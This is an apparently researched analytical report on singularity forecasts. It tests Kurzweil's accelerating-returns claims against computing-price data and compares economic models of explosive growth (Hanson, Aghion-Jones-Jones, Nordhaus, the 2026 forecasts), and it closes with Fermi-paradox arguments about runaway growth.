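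Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value is proportional to the square of the number of its users. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* rejects this as too generous, because doubling the size of the internet doesn't double its value to each user. It uses n log n instead, and so makes knowledge grow as W + W log W. This equation also gives a double exponential, while Metcalfe's square would give the p = 2 hyperbola. Whether the model reaches infinity in finite time therefore depends on how much value an extra user adds to a network, which Kurzweil does not measure.

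### Why 2045

Since the curve never becomes infinite, Kurzweil's date marks when computing crosses a threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people "will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. The appendix's figures come close to this. If $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains around 2049, a year's spending of $1 trillion buys a billion times as much.

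In his book, Kurzweil calls the approach to this threshold the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponential curves have no knees. On an ordinary graph, the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere but said its effects differ. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the internet's forerunner grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but the internet's later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. Both increases look identical on a logarithmic graph.

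This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the knee a fact about people's needs and not about the curve.

### A chart that always ends now

Kurzweil's other main evidence covers the whole of evolution. For major events from the origin of life to the personal computer, he plotted the time until the next event against how long ago each event happened, using logarithmic scales for both. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps range from two billion years, between the origin of life and the appearance of complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

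The line means that each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the time before the present. Write T for the present and (T − t)/C for the gap between events at date t. The number of events per year is one divided by the gap:

events per year = C/(T − t).

This is a hyperbola, and it becomes infinite at T. The computing curve never becomes infinite, and it contains no reference to the present. An exponentially rising rate of events would not produce the straight line either. If the rate had always doubled every decade, events a thousand years ago would have come 2¹⁰⁰ times more slowly than today, and the gap between consecutive events would have been far longer than the age of the universe.

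Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart whose time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. He is right that such an axis can never reach the future, but the thirty years Drum added were already past. If inventions were not arriving weekly, then change had been slower than the pattern predicted.

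Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, went further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that any such chart points to a singularity at its zero point, which is always the present, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. This is only partly right. If major events had come once a century throughout history, the chart would show a flat line and no singularity. And if Franklin had used only the events on Kurzweil's list up to 1800, his line would have flattened near the end, because the last few events were a century or more apart.

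Franklin would have seen the straight line only if he had written his own list, with many events from the 1700s that mattered to him, which he might well have done. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that people who lay out history in powers of ten (10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago) and spread their events evenly along that scale will automatically produce Kurzweil's line. Someone in 1600 would have listed many great events from the previous century, whereas someone today reduces that century to the Reformation and lists radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet for their own.

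The biologist PZ Myers also accused Kurzweil of picking events to suit the trend. Kurzweil argues that the line doesn't depend on his selection. The book combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points still form a line, only a thicker one. Two of the fifteen lists are by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had also merged the other thirteen into 28 "canonical milestones" that Kurzweil presents as further confirmation.

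Combining lists is a good answer to the charge that one author chose badly, but it does not address the blog post's explanation, because all the compilers looked back from nearly the same date. Comparing lists written in, say, 1750, 1850 and 1950 would be a much better test. If the acceleration is real, the gaps in the older lists should stop shrinking well before the lists were written.

### The hyperbola taken literally

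Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepted the milestones and corrected the mathematics. He took Modis's 28 milestones, replaced each gap with its inverse, the number of events per year, and looked for the best-fitting curve. It was

events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t).

The hyperbola fitted to Kurzweil's milestones gives one major change per century about 200 years before 2029 and one per millennium about 2,000 years before. An exponential fitted much worse. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave a singularity date of 2027. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil prints a textbook hyperbola, 1/x, a few pages after his milestone chart, apparently without noticing that the curves have the same shape.

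The fit has an R² of 0.999, so the curve accounts for nearly all the variation. But the rates and dates come from the same list and range from billions of years to decades, so almost any list with steadily shrinking gaps would give a high R². The blog post's straight-line fit to Modis's milestones on an ordinary scale had an R² of only 0.7.

Korotayev also notes that his date almost matches von Foerster's for population, and population growth may explain part of the curve. If more people produce proportionally more advances, as in Kremer's model, the rate of events over the last two thousand years should follow world population. Dividing Korotayev's formula by von Foerster's gives about one milestone per century for every billion people. The anonymous blogger had earlier made a similar calculation and got two. This account can't explain the part of the chart before humans existed, and it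 implies that the rate of milestones should have stopped accelerating when population did.

Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around 2029. He interprets that date as an inflection point, after which he expects the pace of change to slow gradually.

His formula also predicts between three and four milestones from 2005 to 2025, each comparable to the cluster that contains the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. Modis has argued that the milestones an accelerating series required did not appear. A defender could cite the smartphone, gene editing and large language models. Because no rule fixes in advance what counts as a milestone, neither side can settle the matter, and the chart is weak evidence about the present.

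### S-curves and innovation per head

Modis's broader objection, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, is that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve, and this applies to the computing curve as well. The two are hard to tell apart at first. When growth has reached 13% of the S-curve's ceiling, the exponential is only 15% ahead of the S-curve, but beyond that the difference becomes difficult to miss. Modis thinks a process below about 10% of its ceiling is too small to affect society much. So a trend that looks explosive today has a ceiling between seven and ten times its present size.

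The lower bound is the weak step in the argument. Computing per dollar had affected society for decades and still went on to improve many thousandfold, so a technology's effect doesn't depend on how close it is to its ceiling. Modis compares people impressed by early growth to a cell in a seedling's root, which might find a few centimetres unimaginably large. But humans are the ones the technology affects, so their scale is the relevant one.

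Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. He counts five in computing (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and says a new one takes over whenever the old one nears its limit. He expected Moore's law to end "no later than the year 2019" and three-dimensional chips to succeed it. In his view, this can continue until intelligence saturates the universe. Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but says slow periods separate them. Even without those slow periods, successive S-curves may add up to steady exponential growth, whereas Kurzweil's law requires each curve to be faster than the last.

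In 2005, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, reached the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. He found that innovation per head peaked in 1873 and has declined since, and that American patents per head peaked in 1915. Kurzweil called the list of innovations arbitrary, which is fair, but the complaint applies equally to the milestones Kurzweil uses.

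Huebner's result challenges the assumption, also used in Kremer's model, that each person continues to produce as many ideas as before. It doesn't show that progress slowed overall. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could halve while the yearly total doubled. A simple count also gives the transistor the same weight as a minor gadget.

### Computing prices since 2005

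Kurzweil's claim about computing is more precise than the milestones, and there are now twenty more years of data to check it. He was still forecasting acceleration in 2009, when he told the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student in the 1960s. He expected it to do so again in the next 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months.

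As Kurzweil expected, a successor to the ordinary processor emerged. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, became the standard hardware for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tracked data-centre chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker, from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of calculations on 16-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. But release prices rose by about 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, doubling every two years. For 32-bit calculations, performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

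Growth has been somewhat faster lately. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it, finds that performance per dollar rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 1.7 years in November 2026. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

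| Period | What was measured | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula, mid-period (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910–1950 | Kurzweil's machines | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1950–1966 | Kurzweil's machines | 2 | 2.0 |
| Around 2000 | Kurzweil's machines | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2006–2021 | GPUs, 32-bit (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mid-2000s–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
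| 2023–2025 | AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The doubling time went back to roughly what it had been in the 1950s and 1960s instead of continuing to shrink. The last three rows use different chips and different measures, so the apparent shortening from 2.5 to 1.7 years may not be a real trend. Some of the recent gain also comes from using less precise numbers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that chipmakers can keep doing this.

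The level of computing power per dollar is also far below Kurzweil's formula. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) prices a leading 2025 chip at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so $1,000 buys about 5.6 × 10¹³ per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, about 900 times more, and had passed 5.6 × 10¹³ by around 2016. This comparison may be too strict, because he meant simpler calculations than 16-bit ones. But Epoch AI's average for late 2025, which counts every bit of every calculation separately, is still about 35 times lower than the formula's figure.

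Other hardware has slowed more. Kurzweil applied his law to memory as well as computation, but hard-disk prices per unit of storage fell by only about 9% a year between 2010 and 2022, and the memory per dollar of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown by about 9% a year.

The recent rise in AI chip spending is an unusually strong test of Kurzweil's spending mechanism. Revenue from the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In Kurzweil's equation, a fifteenfold rise in spending should make the growth rate of computing per dollar fifteen times higher. No increase on that scale is visible, though the full effect may not have arrived, because chip design takes years to respond and AI chips are only part of all computing. The money did buy more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to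 train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than computing per dollar.

If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years from its 2025 level, with no rise in the growth rate, $1,000 will buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for one human brain by about 2038 and for all human brains by about 2094. These dates are 15 and 45 years later than his predictions of 2023 and 2049.

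## Economic output: faster steady growth, ever-rising growth or infinite output

Kremer and Roodman explained the long rise in growth by a feedback that operates all the time. The economist Robin Hanson described much the same record without such a feedback in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his account, the world economy has had only three growth rates, each constant while it lasted, and growth sped up only during the transitions between them.

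### Three eras and perhaps a fourth

Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest ones with population figures from genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points over two million years. He then looked for a few exponential curves that together came closest to the data, and his preferred fit uses three.

| Era | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Growth in output over the era |
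| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | unfinished |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time the economy would eventually approach in Hanson's fit, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. His formula lets each era blend with the one before, either abruptly or slowly. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so that changeover is slow, and industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020 in the fit. When Hanson wrote, the actual doubling time was about 15 years. He used that figure a decade later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, along with 250,000 years for hunting and 900 years for farming.

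Hanson assumed that the next era would speed up growth by about as much as earlier changes had. He had three ratios for those earlier speed-ups, between about 150 and 240, one of them based on the growth of animal brains before humans existed. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum he gave a week to a month. That range only works with the 6.3 years, because dividing 15 years by the 60- to 250-fold speed-ups in the same article gives three weeks to three months. The estimates agree closely because the three ratios happened to be similar, which is weak evidence that the next one will be too.

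His dates are much less certain. If every era lasted the same number of doublings, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", and he counts the arrival of farming and industry as singularities. On this definition, the growth rate needs to rise by a large factor only once and can then stay constant. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year at a steady rate. In Hanson's illustration, growth in 2041 is only 6% faster than before (for example, 3.2% a year instead of 3%), but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

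Hanson's curve also never becomes infinite. The growth rate of a sum of two exponentials is a weighted average of their two rates, so it moves from the slower towards the faster and never passes it. Roodman points out that only an endless series of eras could produce a literal singularity. If each era lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, an era with two-week doublings would last 18 weeks, the next 20 hours and the one after that eight minutes. Infinitely many eras would then fit into a little over 18 weeks. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect such a series, and expects that physical limits will stop growth from speeding up, within a few decades of the next era.

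### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson's three-era formula fits the record better than a hyperbola does. Its average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola he could find, which reached infinity in 2004. However, his formula should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

The two descriptions are also more alike than this comparison suggests. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting era, and growth then became about 240 times faster. For the farming era, the figures were about 190-fold and 150 times. Over each complete step, the growth rate therefore rose almost in proportion to output. It would do the same on a hyperbola with a feedback exponent p of about 1.9, so Hanson's eras follow, in steps, a curve very like von Foerster's.

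A hyperbola requires growth to have sped up throughout the farming era, while steps require it to have been steady. Kremer's own figures show no acceleration for five thousand years, which favours the steps. So does Roodman's finding that output in 1820 was surprisingly high for his smooth model. In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". But he objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether p was 2, when any p above 1 leads to infinite output. Roodman's own estimate is 1.55. He also knew of no simple set of equations that would produce episodes.

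Another participant in that discussion suggested that a small part of the economy growing much faster than the rest would have little effect on total growth until it became large, when total growth would speed up quite suddenly. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would add about five percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of the economy. Hanson gave scientific journals as a possible historical example. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He also suggested that a new way of growing might be impossible until the economy reached a certain size, which would explain why faster growth had not started earlier.

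Neither description has predicted recent growth well. Hanson's preferred formula implies that the world economy grew by 5.0% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, but actual growth over those years averaged about 3.7%. Roodman's curve was also too high. The long record makes it very likely that large accelerations are possible, but it can't show whether another is coming.

### When growth explodes

Growth could also keep accelerating instead of settling at a new rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In a Type I explosion, such as a double exponential, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, such as a hyperbola, output becomes infinite in finite time. They place Kurzweil in the first group and Vinge in the second, although Vinge gave no equation.

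A Type I explosion needs two things. Machines must be able to do every task in the production of goods, and technology must keep improving. Adding machines normally brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do everything, that limit disappears, and output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, K, and to technology, A:

Y = A × K.

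Suppose that people invest a share s of output in new machines, that a share δ of the machines wears out each year, and that technology improves at rate g. Then

growth rate of output = g + s × A − δ.

If technology stops improving, the growth rate is constant, and the economy has only moved to faster steady growth. If A, the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, keeps growing exponentially, so does s × A, where s is the share of output invested, and output grows double-exponentially. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 2% a year. Output would grow by 5.3% a year at first, 13.7% after 35 years and 30% after 70.

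For a Type II explosion, machines must improve technology as well as use it. In the simplest case, people still make the goods and machines do all the research:

dA/dt = K × A^φ.

The number φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if each idea makes the next one easier to find and negative if it makes the next one harder. Better technology raises output, and part of that output pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. If φ is positive, this loop makes output infinite at a finite date. If φ is 0, growth is exponential, and if φ is negative, the growth rate falls.

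Many economists think that ideas are becoming harder to find, which suggests a low or negative φ. But the condition is easier to meet if machines also make goods. Let machines do a share a of the work of making goods and a share b of the work of research, and let σ measure how strongly ideas raise output. Aghion and colleagues show that output becomes infinite if

[σ / (1 − a)] × [b / (1 − φ)] > 1.

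The first bracket is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when ideas improve by 1%. The second is the percentage by which ideas eventually improve when there are 1% more machines. If their product is above 1, each trip round the loop returns more than went in. (The published proof contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and corrected.)

This condition doesn't require complete automation. If a, b and φ are all one half, any σ above one half is enough. Even if ideas became much harder to find, with φ = −3, output would explode if σ were 1 and machines did all the research and more than three quarters of the work of making goods. But if machines did only a third of each, the product would be 0.125, far below the threshold. An economy could therefore automate a great deal without an explosion and then cross the threshold.

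The formula makes the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can substitute one task for another, is 1. An elasticity of 1 means that people keep spending the same share of their income on each task however cheap it becomes, while 0 means that they need tasks in fixed proportions. With an elasticity below 1, the scarcest task eventually limits output, and an explosion requires machines to do every task.

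### The bottleneck objection

Suppose a job takes 100 days and consists of stages that must follow one another. If AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous, the remaining stages still take ten days, so the whole job is ten times faster. If AI made those 90 days of work only a hundred times faster, the job would take 10.9 days, so going from a hundredfold to an infinite speedup saves just 0.9 days. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

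Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy, where growth depends more on what is "essential and yet hard to improve" than on what people already do well. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement. The same problem could slow AI research if experiments need scarce computing power.

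Hanson (1998) made a similar argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* He noted that if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery. He doubted that any single technology could quickly start explosive growth. He later argued in IEEE Spectrum that such a technology would have to replace human labour, which receives about two thirds of income in rich countries, because no other input has a large enough share.

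The tenfold limit holds only if the stages must be done in fixed proportions. If people can do a little less of the slow work and more of the instant work, the limit is higher. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making 90% of the economy's work instantaneous would raise output a hundredfold.

A bottleneck also limits how large the economy can become, but doesn't directly limit how fast it gets there. If output rises tenfold over 50 years, it grows 4.7% a year, and if it does so over ten years, it grows 26% a year. The bottleneck objection therefore works well against infinite output, but it works against a decade or two of extremely fast growth only if the remaining slow tasks hold output down from early on.

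A more basic reply is that AI may take over the remaining tenth too. The effect on growth then depends on how quickly the unautomated share shrinks. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining work every year, the job gets 11% faster each year without end, which is steady exponential growth. If AI instead takes over five percentage points of the original work every year, nothing is left after 20 years. The speed-up in year t is then 20/(20 − t), the same hyperbola as in this report's first worked example. It becomes infinite at t = 20 because the formula treats automated work as instantaneous, whereas real machines take some time.

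In Aghion and colleagues' model of a whole economy, output can grow at a steady rate even as automation approaches 100%, provided machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Machines eventually account for only about a third of income, because the few tasks left to people become very expensive. This could explain why two centuries of automation have not produced a lasting acceleration in growth.

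Others expect faster growth long before automation is complete. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at 50–70%. If all work had to be done in sequence, automating 30% of it would raise output by at most 43%, equal to about two years of 20% growth. Growth that fast could last only if automation kept spreading or people could easily substitute some tasks for others. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration.

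The historical evidence is more favourable to the bottleneck view. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation raises output mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines, but it does so task by task, and the tasks that people still do hold back total output.

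There may also be tasks that no intelligence can improve. Aghion and colleagues describe a superintelligence that becomes infinitely capable at cognitive work while physical work remains essential. Output would then depend on whether the superintelligence could invent ways to speed up the physical work. If physical productivity has a limit, the model's measure of intelligence could reach a literal singularity while output does not.

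### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that a growth explosion had already begun. He concluded in the 2015 version that the central question was how well information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour. If it substitutes well, the economy should shift towards information technology as computing becomes cheaper, and growth should speed up.

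He turned this into seven tests, most of them on American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises all of them except the one on what consumers buy.

| What to measure | If a singularity were approaching | What the data showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Slowing |
| Share of income going to capital | Heading for 100% | Rising, but over a century away |
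| Price of capital goods | Falling very fast | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising fast | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Becoming dominant | Rising, but over a century away |
| Wage growth | Speeding up | Slowing |
| Spending on goods that get cheaper | A rising share of the total | No such shift |

Five of the seven tests failed. The other two trended toward a singularity, but at the rates Nordhaus measured, it would be more than 100 years away.

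These tests are useful because they define in advance what would count as evidence, which Kurzweil's list of milestones does not. A serious weakness is that the estimates of a century or more assume the capital share and the information share will keep rising at their recent pace, which people who expect a singularity dispute. The tests would also give little warning of a sudden change like Hanson's. In his illustration, growth is less than 0.4% faster than normal in the year before the change becomes noticeable. The wage test is doubtful too, because wages could fall if machines replaced workers instead of helping them. The results are good evidence that no explosion had started by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about what happens when machines can do most human work.

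### Slowing growth and the argument of 2026

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the main trend in American productivity growth was a slowdown. Output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970 and about 1.6% a year between 1970 and 2014. Gordon attributed this to electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing having changed life in ways that could happen only once, while computers improved a narrower range of activities. By his figures, the computer boom raised productivity growth for only about a decade, from the mid-1990s.

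The slowdown looks smaller over a longer period. American growth has been about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Roodman finds this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration, and thinks it could be a temporary departure from accelerating growth or the start of a slowdown.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across many countries and periods, productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, which favours the slowdown. Productivity that rose from 100 to 101 this year would later rise from 200 to 201, so its growth rate would halve. Constant yearly gains correspond to p = 0, whereas Roodman estimated p = 1.55 from the record since 10,000 BCE. The two figures measure different things, but they cannot both be a good guide to the next fifty years.

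Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested economic growth of 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas responded to these AI industry forecasts in September 2026 with *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI capabilities are exploding and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%. But they think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

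They recommend thinking first about how rich people will be. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles incomes in 15 years, already a huge change, and 16.6% a year multiplies them by ten in the same time. They argue that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold. AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on what it produces instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials. Firms must invest and find buyers. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value. AI must also make technology improve explosively by automating research.

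The last assumption matters a lot over 15 years. In the Type I example above, machines can make everything from the first day but technology improves by only 2% a year, and growth takes about 22 years to pass 10%. If people invested half of output instead of a quarter, growth would start at 13.7% without any acceleration in technology. So the claim that all five assumptions are necessary is probably too strong, although nobody has shown that a rich country would invest at that rate.

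John Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He thought that people who worked with computers mistook progress in their own field for progress everywhere. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day. He considers the review's discussion of demand the most relevant part now. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and people buy only five times as much, their spending on it halves, so further improvements in computing matter less to total output. This explains well why decades of Moore's law did not speed up growth. It applies less clearly to AI that can do a large share of all work, since the sector it improves would no longer be small.

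Other economists also expect modest effects. Charles Jones thinks AI could well accelerate growth but that weak links will slow the process. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets his article as a case for only modest gains in the medium term. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected American growth to reach only 3.5% a year by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, even if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030.

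The forecasts on both sides are growth rates for some future date and don't cover whether the rate would keep rising afterwards. If growth reached 30% a year and then held steady, it would be a singularity in Hanson's sense but neither of the two types of explosion that Aghion and colleagues describe.

Moll and Imas have also bet that American income per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their article's, since growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict the article but would not lose them the bet.

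## The absence of visible alien civilisations as evidence against runaway growth

The evidence so far comes from a single civilisation with a short record. If there are others, many have had far longer to grow. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory where all the aliens were. The Milky Way has around 100 billion stars and is about ten billion years old, so even if civilisations seldom arise, many should have arisen by now, and some should have spread far enough for people to notice. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the fact that nobody has noticed any.

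Some people treat the silence as evidence about growth. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If runaway growth were attainable, some civilisation older than ours would have attained it.
2. Its effects would be visible from Earth.
3. Nobody has seen such effects.
4. So runaway growth is probably not attainable.

The blog post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* applies this argument to AI. It combines two rules of thumb, that humanity isn't special (Copernicanism) and that trends tend to continue. If AI kept growing after taking over its home planet, it would eventually make its star brighten, dim or disappear. Humanity's energy use has risen by about seven powers of ten, and using all the light of one star would take about 13 more. Since nobody has seen stars behave like this, the blogger expects some unknown limit to stop the trend within the next five to seven powers of ten.

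In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) give an earlier and more careful version of the argument. They suggest that "exponential or other faster-growth is not a sustainable development pattern for intelligent civilizations". Fast-growing civilisations would then slow down or collapse before anyone saw them, while slow-growing ones could still exist. They don't claim to have proved this, since failing to see something doesn't prove it isn't there.

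The astronomer Michael Hart had supplied much of the reasoning in 1975, when he argued that a spacefaring species would fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. But Hart concluded that we are alone, which implies no limit on growth. The absence of visible aliens suggests a limit on our own growth only if we also assume that we resemble other civilisations. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, states that if we are typical, whatever stopped the others will very probably stop us.

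### Whether anyone older exists

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that most Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, by about 1.8 billion years at the median. If civilisations are common, most of them therefore had an enormous head start on ours, but they may not be common.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through the universe: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, animals with many cells, tool users with big brains, our present stage, and a "colonization explosion". None of the billion trillion stars whose past we can see seems to have gone through all nine, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, we may already have done the hard part. If it lies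 ahead, our prospects are bleak, and they are worse if the earlier steps were easy.

Hanson thinks most of the filter lies in the biological steps. A common objection is that life appeared early in Earth's history, which makes its origin look easy. He answers with an example. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail, but when you succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although the last is a hundred times harder than the third. We exist only because every step succeeded in time, so we can learn very little about how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth.

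Hanson fits the fossil record with about nine hard steps, each taking roughly 30 billion years on average, longer than the age of the universe. Naudé cites a 2025 objection to such models by Mills and colleagues, who argue that humans arrived late because the Earth's environment only recently became suitable for them, and that a series of unlikely steps is not needed to explain the timing. If they are right, civilisations could be much more common than Hanson thinks.

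In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations was never very surprising. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor ignores the chance that several are small at once. In a simplified example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars and nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives 100 civilisations and makes the chance of an empty galaxy about 1 in 10⁴³. Accounting for the full range of values raises that chance to about 21%. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because some of the possible galaxies are extremely crowded.

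We are very uncertain how common alien civilisations are, especially because we know little about the origin of life. Given that we have detected none, Sandberg and his co-authors put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and alone in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. They also reject the inference that civilisations must usually be short-lived.

If visible runaway growth is impossible, we are sure to see no sign of alien civilisations. If it is possible and older civilisations usually attain it, we see none only when no older civilisation lives within view. By Bayes' rule, seeing nothing multiplies the odds in favour of runaway growth by the chance, estimated before looking, that no older civilisation was within view. Someone who started with even odds should now put runaway growth at 9% if they thought that chance was 10%, and at 29% if they thought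 it was 40%. The argument is strong only for people who were already confident that older civilisations would be within view.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil starts from the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects a civilisation to go from its first computing machines to spreading outwards at close to the speed of light in only a few centuries. Any civilisation even slightly ahead of ours should therefore have transformed its surroundings already. Since we see no sign of this, he thinks we are probably first.

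Kurzweil and the critics agree that if older civilisations existed and runaway growth were attainable, we could see the results, and that since we see none, at least one of these assumptions is false. Kurzweil rejects the first because he is confident about the second. A commenter on the AIpocalypse post asked why its author didn't do the same. The author replied that we would then be unique, which would need explaining. But hard steps in biology are a possible explanation, and in that case it isn't odd that we are the ones asking, since only a species that has passed them can ask.

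### Civilisations that are too far away

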